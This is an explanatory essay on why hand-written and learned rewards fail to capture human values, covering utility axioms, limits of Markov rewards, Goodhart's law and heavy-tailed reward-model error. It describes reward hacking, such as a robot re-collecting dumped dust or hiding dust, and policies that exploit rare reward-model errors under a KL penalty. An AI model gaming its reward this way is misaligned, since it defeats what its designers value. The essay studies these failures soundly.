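# Why hand-written and learned rewards both fall short of what people value

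## What are explicit and implicit rewards meant to represent?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. After each action, a program returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that actions that brought high rewards become more likely. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots this way, and each time someone has to decide where the reward comes from.

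An explicit reward is one that people write down, such as a formula, a game score or a test that a piece of software passes or fails. An implicit reward is one that a program learns from how people behave or from what they judge to be good. Both are meant to represent what people value. The true utility is the function that ranks outcomes by what people value, and usually nobody knows it in full. The proxy is the function that the training procedure maximises in its place.

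Proxies are common well outside computing. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth notes that people who care about education measure test scores, those who care about health count steps, and those who care about welfare track GDP. Neth also grants that proxies are useful because they let people make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure. A proxy can therefore be worth using even when it differs from true utility, and any trouble comes from pushing it as high as it will go.

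### Utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If only the order matters, any numbers that increase from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff will do, so 0, 1, 2 describes the traveller as well as 0, 1, 100.

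When outcomes depend on chance, ranking them is not enough. Comparing gambles by their average outcome makes sense only if the spacing between the numbers is meaningful too. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the 5 is relabeled as a 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

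We can work out the spacing between the utilities by offering the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varying the odds until the lottery is as attractive as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. This is also the lottery's expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

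This assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility in the first place, and it is fair to ask why anyone should. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered in the 1940s by starting from preferences instead. They laid down four conditions, or axioms, on how a person ranks lotteries, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate with fruit and chocolate:

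- Completeness: between any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Liking an apple and a banana equally is allowed. Having no view at all is not.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. Preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip for "apple or chocolate" to a flip of the same coin for "banana or chocolate", however the coin is weighted.
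- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. The traveller's three quarters is such a break-even point.

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. The function only describes the preferences, so the person doesn't need to calculate anything. The next section discusses the dispute over whether human values meet the four conditions.

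The function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that the preferences it describes stay the same if we multiply all the utilities by the same positive number or add the same number to each. The traveller's 0, 3/4 and 1 could equally be 1, 4 and 5 (multiply by four, add one). A utility of 5 therefore means nothing by itself. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, and they are the same on both scales: Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these numbers also can't be used to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two travellers with identical numbers may differ greatly in how much they care where they go.

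### From utility to reward

Unlike the traveller, who makes a single choice, a robot vacuum cleaner makes thousands, and each affects what it can do next. Reinforcement learning handles this with a model called a Markov decision process. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines it in the standard way. The model has a set of states (where the robot is, how dusty each room is, how much charge is left) and a set of actions (drive, turn, switch on the brush). A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and another distribution gives the probability of each starting state. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later.

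Adding up the shrunken rewards along one run gives that run's discounted return:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Since chance plays a part, one policy can produce many runs. Its score is its expected return, the average of G over those runs. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Suppose the robot's battery lasts three steps, the reward is one point per gram of dust, and γ is 0.9. Staying in the hall collects one gram per step and returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Driving to the kitchen uses the first step for travel, collects two grams on each of the other two, and returns 0 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42. Regret is the true utility lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. If these are the only policies available and grams of dust are all that matters, staying in the hall has a regret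 of 0.71. If γ is 0.5 instead, the ranking flips, with 1.75 for the hall and 1.5 for the kitchen. Choosing the discount factor is therefore part of specifying what is worth doing.

Return can be interpreted as utility by treating a complete run as an outcome and a policy as a lottery over runs. The return is then the utility of a run, and the expected return is the expected utility of the lottery. A system that maximises expected return therefore chooses as a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent with that utility function would. The computer scientist Richard Sutton generalised this idea in the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward.

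Bowling and colleagues identified the assumptions behind the hypothesis. Given the four axioms, a suitable reward always exists in a trivial sense. If the reward for each step is the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. But such a reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a perfect memory. Practical systems mostly use a reward that depends only on the latest step, which requires a fifth axiom. When the same step is added to the start of two different histories, the difference in value between them must be multiplied by that step's discount factor, so it shrinks, or stays the same if the factor is 1. An owner who is pleased by the first pass over a carpet and irritated by the second violates this axiom, unless the robot's latest observation shows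 that the carpet is already done.

Given the fifth axiom, an algorithm can construct the reward and the discount factor from the preferences. But it needs those preferences as input, and nobody has a full ranking of their preferences over every lottery over every possible run. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish the case where an agent maximises its own preferences from the case where a machine maximises a designer's preferences. AI training is usually the second case. Even if the designer's preferences are coherent and a matching reward function exists, the designer may have no way to give that function to the machine.

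### One robot, two rewards

To write an explicit reward for the cleaning robot, an engineer might give one point per gram of dust collected, subtract five for each bump against the furniture, and subtract a tenth of a point per second. Anyone can read and check this formula, but it ignores whatever the engineer leaves out. The robot loses no points for smashing a vase if it doesn't bump any furniture on the way. It can also tip dust out of its own bin and collect it again for the same points as dust that was already on the floor.

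To get an implicit reward, the engineer could show the owner pairs of short video clips of the robot at work and ask which she prefers. A program then trains a reward model, which takes in a clip and outputs a number, until the clips she preferred tend to get the higher numbers. Alternatively, the owner could steer the robot by remote control while an algorithm looks for a reward that would make her steering sensible. Either way, she doesn't have to think of vases in advance. If a clip shows one breaking, she picks the other clip. But the reward model is a guess at her values from a limited sample of her choices, and those choices reflect what the camera happened to show and how closely she was watching. Dust pushed under a rug, for example, looks just like dust removed.

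Karwowski and colleagues describe the two routes in similar terms. Most real tasks are too complex for anyone to specify a reward that captures them fully. Learning the reward is also difficult, because the right data can be hard to collect and interpret. A less obvious problem is that training a policy against a learned reward changes the policy's behaviour, so the reward model soon has to score behaviour unlike anything in its training data. A model that was accurate on the owner's clips may be badly wrong about what the robot does after a month of training. They conclude that in practice a reward is usually better thought of as a proxy for the objective than as the objective itself, and this applies to both hand-written and learned rewards.

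Neth distinguishes several ways a proxy can miss its target. It may ignore some of the features that matter, as the engineer's formula ignores the vase. It may include the right features but combine them too simply, for instance by adding them up without weights when some matter more. Or it may track something nobody cares about for its own sake, such as "looks clean on camera", chosen only because it tends to accompany what people do care about.

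Research on language models also uses "implicit reward" in a narrower sense, for a reward that one can calculate from a trained policy's own probabilities. A later section explains that usage. Until then, the phrase means any reward that a program learns from people's behaviour or judgements.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of what can happen when a proxy becomes a target comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks, including Britain's, began to set targets for money supply growth, hoping to control inflation. According to a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

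At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first paper to refer to the law. The reposted account describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis.

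The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A year earlier, *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (Hoskin, 1996) gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar idea, apparently before Goodhart. According to *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), Campbell saw people exploiting the metrics by which others judged them, while Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail when the rules of the system changed.

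The popular wording of Goodhart's law is also too broad. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies offers the thermostat as a counterexample. It both measures and targets the room's temperature, yet the temperature remains a perfectly good measure of what the thermostat controls. Goodhart's remark concerned a regularity linking two quantities, where policymakers controlled one in the hope of moving the other. On this reading, a target is dangerous only to the extent that it differs from what people care about. The two do differ for most of what people want from an AI system, because nobody can measure how helpful an answer is or how well kept a home is as directly as a thermostat measures temperature.

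Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, stay closer to the original, using "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which a later section explains. Karwowski and colleagues predict that in reinforcement learning, raising the proxy should at first improve true utility but reduce it past some point. They illustrate this with exams. Knowledge and exam results normally go together, so a student who wants better marks will at first learn more. With strong enough incentives, the student may also cheat, which raises marks without increasing knowledge. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a system raises its proxy reward in a way that lowers true utility or fails to raise it.

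### How hard is the push?

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search or training process selects for a high proxy score. For language models, a common measure of it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's. To calculate it, one divides each output's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighting each output by its trained probability. Suppose a writing assistant opens letters formally half the time and chattily half the time before training, and formally 90% of the time afterwards. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. It would be 0 if training had changed nothing, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the assistant always opened formally. Over ten independent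 choices like this one, the divergences add up to about 3.7. The order of the policies matters, since swapping them in the formula gives 0.51. The divergence also doesn't show whether training moved the assistant towards the opening the letter-writer prefers, because an assistant that became 90% chatty would score 0.37 as well.

The designer has a proxy that agrees fairly well with true utility on the behaviour seen so far. Training then moves the policy further and further from that behaviour to increase the proxy score. What goes wrong when training maximises the proxy?

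## Can one reward function express what people value?

Engineers can find a perfect reward function only if one exists. If none does, every reward they use is a proxy for what people value, however much thought or data goes into it.

Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that a suitable reward exists for any goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, examine this idea by treating reward as a language in which people state goals. The meaning of a reward function is the ranking of behaviours it produces when the rewards each behaviour earns are added up. Some goals may be impossible to express in this language. People's values may also not contain a full ranking of behaviours to express.

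### What a step-by-step reward assumes

To get a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, preferences must meet the fifth axiom that Bowling and colleagues added to the von Neumann–Morgenstern four. They call it temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, for any step t and any two continuations A and B:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The discount factor γ(t) is never negative, so if A is better than B on its own, A must be at least as good as B when both follow the same first step.

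Someone who likes variety at dinner breaks this axiom. After curry on Monday she prefers pasta on Tuesday, and after pasta on Monday she prefers curry. No fixed utilities for Tuesday's dishes fit both preferences, because the first requires pasta to have the higher utility and the second requires curry to. She can still satisfy the four original axioms, for instance if a two-night menu has a utility of 1 when the dishes differ and 0 when they repeat.

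Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier proposed a similar axiom, called memorylessness, in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). Under this axiom, if two futures start from the same state, the path to that state doesn't affect which of them is better. They find this reasonable when the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future. But the past can matter to people even when it doesn't help predict the future. A diner who ate curry on Monday may prefer something else on Tuesday, even if Monday's meal has no effect on what the kitchen can make.

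### Keep left or keep right

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if it makes all of those policies, and no others, optimal. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable. No Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the rest.

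Even a preference about two choices can be hard to express with one reward function. Suppose a delivery robot meets people at two narrow points in a corridor. Passing on the same side both times is fine, whether left or right, but switching sides confuses people. An engineer tries rewarding a pass on the left with 4 at the first point and 6 at the second, and a pass on the right with 7 at the first and 3 at the second. Staying on either side earns 10 in total, but going right and then left earns 7 + 6 = 13.

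Changing the reward values doesn't help. The two mixed policies together collect the same four rewards as the two consistent ones, so if the consistent policies earn 10 each, the mixed ones earn 20 between them. Neither mixed policy can earn more than 10 if the consistent ones are optimal, so both must earn exactly 10. Any reward that makes "always left" and "always right" optimal therefore makes the mixtures optimal too. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks both second-step rewards by the same factor. Letting one consistent policy earn more than the other doesn't help either. If both still earned more than either mixed policy, their total would be higher than the mixed policies' total, but the two totals must be equal. Abel and colleagues work through the reverse case, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states.

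"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also describes an algorithm that takes a task in a small, fully known environment and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The experiments ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies aren't a sample of human goals, so these shares don't measure how often real tasks are inexpressible, but they suggest that the corridor example is not an isolated case.

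### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, concede that if a task is defined by a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They use a stricter test, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The reward must therefore distinguish better from worse among flawed policies.

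By this test, a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose an assistant serves two aims, and three policies score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on them. An owner who judges each policy by its worse score picks the third. A weighted sum with positive weights always ranks at least one of the other two higher. With equal weights of one half, for example, they each score 5 and the third scores 4. Skalse and Abate examine four ways of combining objectives, and a single Markov reward can express each one only in special cases where the objectives do not conflict.

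| Objective | How it ranks policies | When one Markov reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| LexMax | By the top-priority reward, using the next one only to break ties | When the lower-priority rewards add nothing to the ranking |
| MaxMin | By the lowest of the scores | When the same reward always gives the lowest score |
| MaxSat | By the number of thresholds reached | When the choice of policy never affects whether a threshold is reached |
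| ConSat | By the second reward, once the first reaches a threshold | When both rewards rank policies alike, or the choice of policy can't affect whether the threshold is reached |

Risk aversion is also hard to express with a reward function. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a utility that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, which gives the guaranteed option 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate asked whether a second reward could produce a return that is the first reward's return transformed in this way. They proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, the only order-preserving changes are multiplying the return by a positive number and adding a constant. This excludes the exponential, logarithmic, quadratic and other standard risk-averse functions. Whether a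 gamble is worth taking can depend on how much one has already gained, which a Markov reward does not track. The theorem requires the transformation to hold for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. A suitable reward may exist in an environment where many sequences are impossible, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and the reward may not work in another.

Skalse and Abate call a task "modal" if it concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "always be able to return to the start", which a robot can obey without ever going back. In any one building, an engineer could list the places the robot couldn't return from and penalise entering them. But no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in all environments, because a place that is safe in one building may be a trap in another. Such instructions are useful when the designer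 doesn't know the environment well, for example when a robot trains in simulation and then works in a real house.

### When people have no full ranking

These results all assume that the designer has a definite ranking and is looking for a reward that matches it. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), the dominant approach to alignment assumes that preferences represent human values adequately.

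Psychologists including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways in which people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people can have a goal without pursuing it well, so erratic behaviour doesn't prove that the goal is incoherent. But this reply doesn't help if the goal itself is incomplete.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better. If they were equal, a slight improvement to one should have settled the choice. Yet we can imagine him learning that he would be a little more useful to the Free French than he had thought, and remaining just as torn. This "small improvement test" suggests that the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they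 aren't equal, which completeness rules out.

Philosophers disagree about what the test establishes. Wang reports that a minority think either one option is better or the two are equal, and the student can't tell which. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the words "better", "worse" and "equally good". The dispute matters for reward design because, if the student is merely ignorant, a correct pair of numbers exists and more thought or evidence might reveal it. If the options are incomparable, any reward that ranks them adds a preference he doesn't have.

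Designers routinely add such preferences. Wang describes self-driving cars that choose a path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights represent a defensible moral judgement. Learned rewards can also add preferences, less visibly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people who compare two of a language model's answers usually have to pick one and cannot report that the two are incomparable. Someone who finds them incomparable may pick at random and choose differently the next time, which makes her choices look irrational in the data the system learns from.

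In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, Spizzirri argues, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because there are no correct weights to discover. A system could keep a list of options that no alternative beats on every value, but it would eventually have to act on one of them. Spizzirri also argues that facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, and that a capable AI system changes the world for which its designers specified its values. He applies these arguments to any specification that its designers have closed to revision, but accepts that fixed specifications often suffice for limited, supervised tools.

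Spizzirri gives too little support for the step from Berlin's pluralism to the claim that no utility function exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes values that lack a common measure from options that nobody can rank. A voter may have no unit for converting liberty into equality and still be sure which of two constitutions is better. A utility function requires only that people can rank the options, including gambles between them. The case of Sartre's student therefore challenges the reward hypothesis more directly than Berlin's pluralism does, though it is hard to know how many real choices resemble his.

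Continuity is open to doubt as well. Someone may hold that no saving of time justifies any added risk of killing a person. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, formalise this attitude as "Safety First", under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The break-even point that Continuity requires then doesn't exist, so a single utility number can't represent these preferences. Hausner (1954) proved that a list of numbers still can, if one compares the lists as a dictionary orders words, looking at the second number only when the first ones tie. The drawback of such strict priority is that if every route across town carries a slightly different risk of a fatal crash, a taxi that follows this rule always takes the safest and never considers the journey time.

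### Memory, richer states and redescribed outcomes

The corridor problem disappears if the reward can depend on the whole history. The reward can then be 10 at the second meeting if the robot passes on the same side as before, and 0 otherwise. A history-based reward exists for any preferences that meet the four original axioms described in the previous section. But the number of possible histories multiplies with each step, and 20 meetings with two choices each give more than a million. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a realistic target for learning.

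A simpler remedy is to store the relevant part of the past in the state. If the robot's state records which side it took first, the reward for the second meeting is Markov again. Bowling and colleagues recommend the same fix for a case of risk aversion. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, while choosing the opposite of the first number always gives exactly 1. An agent that dislikes variance enough prefers the steady total, but it must remember the first number to get it. This remedy depends on the designer knowing which part of the past matters, and the engineer in the previous section who forgot about the vase wouldn't have thought to record whether it was broken.

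Adding memory doesn't let a reward function express goals that violate Independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate it. For example, a taxi firm might want as many fares as possible with an average of at most one complaint a day. Plan A brings 10 fares and one complaint. Plan B brings 12 fares and two complaints, so the firm prefers A. Suppose each plan is then mixed half and half with a quiet plan that brings 4 fares and no complaints. The mixture with A averages 7 fares, and the mixture with B averages 8 fares and exactly one complaint. The firm now prefers the mixture with B, although under Independence its preference shouldn't change.

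A more general reply to such cases is "consequentialising", which means including whatever people care about in the description of the outcome. Suppose a parent has one concert ticket and two children, and doesn't mind which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. This seems to violate Independence, which makes the toss no better than giving the ticket to either child. The conflict disappears if we treat "getting the ticket by a fair toss" and "getting it by the parent's choice" as different outcomes. Neth uses this move to include fairness and justice in true utility. He doesn't have to defend consequentialism as a moral theory, because the function only has to represent what people value. The reply preserves the axioms but makes the reward harder to write, since a program must recognise whether a toss was fair. And if we can redescribe every apparent violation this way,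 the axioms rule out very little.

Designers can also abandon the single Markov reward. Skalse and Abate note that specialised algorithms already handle some of the multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks that ordinary rewards can't express. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways to specify an objective, including logical formulas about whole runs and "reward machines" that switch between reward functions as events occur. They found that none is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with current techniques. They also observe that many methods for learning a reward from people assume a Markov reward, so they inherit its limits.

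### Obeying the axioms is not enough

The axioms might seem to offer a way to avoid writing a reward at all. If we make sure that an AI system's preferences are complete, transitive and so on, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides the utility function for free. Neth considers this strategy under the name "obey the axioms" and rejects it. The theorem guarantees that some utility function describes the system's preferences, but it places no restriction on which one. A cleaning robot that maximises the expected number of broken vases satisfies all four axioms. Neth points out that a system could satisfy them and still kill everyone. (Whether trained AI systems do satisfy them is a separate question, which a later section discusses.)

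Neth argues that getting the system to learn people's preferences, as well as obey the axioms, is no easier than constructing a proxy. Under the theorem's assumptions, learning someone's preferences is the same task as learning her utility function, so the designer still has to find the right function among all the coherent ones.

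## Why does maximising a proxy pull it away from its target?

Even if a true utility function exists and the proxy closely matches it on everything the designer has seen, maximising the proxy can still go wrong, because searching for high scores also finds outputs whose scores are too high. The harm depends on how large the proxy's errors can get and whether they are larger for bad outputs than for good ones.

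### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant model a decision-maker who can't observe the goal directly and so accepts only options that score above a threshold on a proxy. They distinguish four ways the proxy and the goal can diverge.

In the regressional case, the proxy is the goal plus some noise. A university that admits the top scorers in an entrance exam selects for both ability and luck on the day, so its new students would on average do a little worse on a second exam. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact proxy.

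In the extremal case, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the target no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. A rule that predicts storm damage well from ordinary readings will then underestimate the damage from the strongest winds.

These two effects arise from selection alone. The causal case requires an intervention that breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, a teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the class average without teaching the pupils anything more. In the adversarial case, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

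The mechanisms often occur together. When the cleaning robot tips out its dust and collects it again, it intervenes on the measure, as the teacher does. If training also leads the robot to behave unlike anything in the reward model's data, the extremal effect occurs too.

### The optimiser's curse and Goodhart's curse

Suppose an output's proxy score U is the sum of its true utility V and an error X. V and X are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and the same variance. If an output scores 4, V and X must have the same expected value, because they are interchangeable in this set-up. They add up to 4, so each has an expected value of 2. The output's true utility is therefore only half its score on average, and this shortfall is the regressional effect.

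If the variances differ, the formula is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

When the error has a quarter of the variance of true utility, a score of 4 implies an expected true utility of 3.2. When it has three times the variance, the same score implies an expected true utility of 1. In both cases a higher score still means a higher expected true utility, so the top-scoring output remains the best choice, though its expected true utility is lower than its score.

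Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because overestimating an option makes the analyst more likely to choose it. If three options are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 such options, it averages about 2.04. The average gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value is smaller when the options really differ in value. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put this gap at 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

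Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior belief about how good such options usually are and moves each estimate towards it, as in the formula above. This lowers the analyst's expectations, and it can also change the choice, but only if some estimates are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains AI alignment concepts, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the standard deviation of their errors is $100. If the errors are normally distributed, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate chooses a losing one about nine times in ten. It loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for picking at random.

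Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse". When an AI system maximises a proxy, its training or planning implicitly searches an enormous space of possible behaviours, and a wider search tends to find larger errors. Outputs that the proxy greatly overrates are over-represented among those with high scores, so a system that favours high scores will tend to select them even if it isn't hostile to its designers.

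Arbital argues that designers can't solve this problem just by having the system treat its proxy as an uncertain estimate of human values and correct it as it learns more, because they must still define what the proxy is an estimate of. Suppose they define human values as whatever human brains want most, and a more advanced system scans a brain and concludes that the answer is heroin. Better evidence has removed the system's uncertainty about what the definition implies, but the definition itself was wrong. The Bayesian remedy has a similar weakness, because a wide enough search will also find any flaws in the prior or in the estimates of how noisy each score is.

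According to Arbital, nobody had yet worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. In the normal model above, after all, maximising the proxy is still the best strategy.

### Light and heavy tails

Part of the answer is how quickly very large values become rare in the tails of the distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Wealth is heavy-tailed, but height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

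The tails of the distributions of true utility and error determine what a very high score probably consists of. Suppose both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and they add up to a score of 8. An even split, with 4 from each, is about nine million times as likely as a true utility of 0 and an error of 8. If both instead follow a heavy-tailed power law, with density proportional to 1/x⁴ for values of 1 and above, a split of 7 and 1 is about 27 times as likely as 4 and 4. With heavy tails, one large term usually makes up most of a high score, and if the error has the heavier tail, that term is nearly always the error.

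El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse several cases in which the proxy's error is independent of true utility. They keep only the outputs with the highest proxy scores and track how the correlation between proxy and true utility among them changes as the cutoff rises.

If true utility and the proxy's error are both normally distributed, the correlation between the proxy and true utility shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as the cutoff on the proxy score rises. When the error's standard deviation is a tenth of true utility's, the correlation remains clearly positive until the cutoff keeps only about one output in 5 × 10²¹.

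The result is worse if true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. As the score increases, expected true utility rises and then levels off, at 0.90 if the error averages 0.1. After that, a higher score reflects only a larger error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.

If the error follows a power law, expected true utility first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back towards 0.5, the average with no selection. While it falls, the proxy and true utility are negatively correlated among the top scorers, even though the error is independent of true utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law. For example, suppose the error's density falls as 1/x⁴ and an output must score at least 10 to pass. An output with a true utility of 1 passes if its error is at least 9, while an output with a true utility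 of 0 needs an error of at least 10. For this power law, errors above any such cut-off average 1.5 times the cut-off. Among the outputs that pass, those with a true utility of 1 therefore score 1 + 13.5 = 14.5 on average, and those with a true utility of 0 score 15.

When true utility also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If true utility has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, because the highest scores come from outputs with exceptionally high true utility.

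In all these cases, the error is independent of true utility, so a better output is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. Too much selection can erase the whole gain, but the outputs that pass are still at least as good, on average, as a random sample.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

When developers train a language model against a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training then maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from that policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the behaviour on which the reward model was accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed.

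A policy can get a huge reward on very rare occasions while barely increasing its KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy produces outputs with a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³. We raise that probability to 10/t and scale down the probability of all other outputs in proportion. Since each of these outputs has a reward above t, the average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more. If t is 1,000, the new policy produces such outputs 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15. If t is 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence is only about 0.0003. This method fails when the proxy reward has a light tail. If the starting probability is e⁻ᵗ instead of 1/t³, the same change produces a divergence of about 10, even when t is very large.

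True utility gains almost nothing from this change. The policy behaves as before in nearly every case, and if true utility is light-tailed, the rare exceptions can't raise its average much. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The proxy reward grows without limit, while true utility ends up no higher than at the start. They also show that the problem isn't specific to KL divergence. If we keep only outputs whose proxy reward is above a threshold, and the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true utility returns to its starting value as the threshold rises.

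The KL theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which may leave room for true utility to rise. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. A system might be able to adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. To make the exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence, it must either exploit less often or let its normal answers get worse. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, it loses less reward by letting its normal answers get worse.

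Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger of which was Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards looked roughly normal for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model but were harder to classify for 30,000 random strings. The team then used an attack algorithm to search for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring string found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results suggest light-tailed errors, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and newer reward models may differ.

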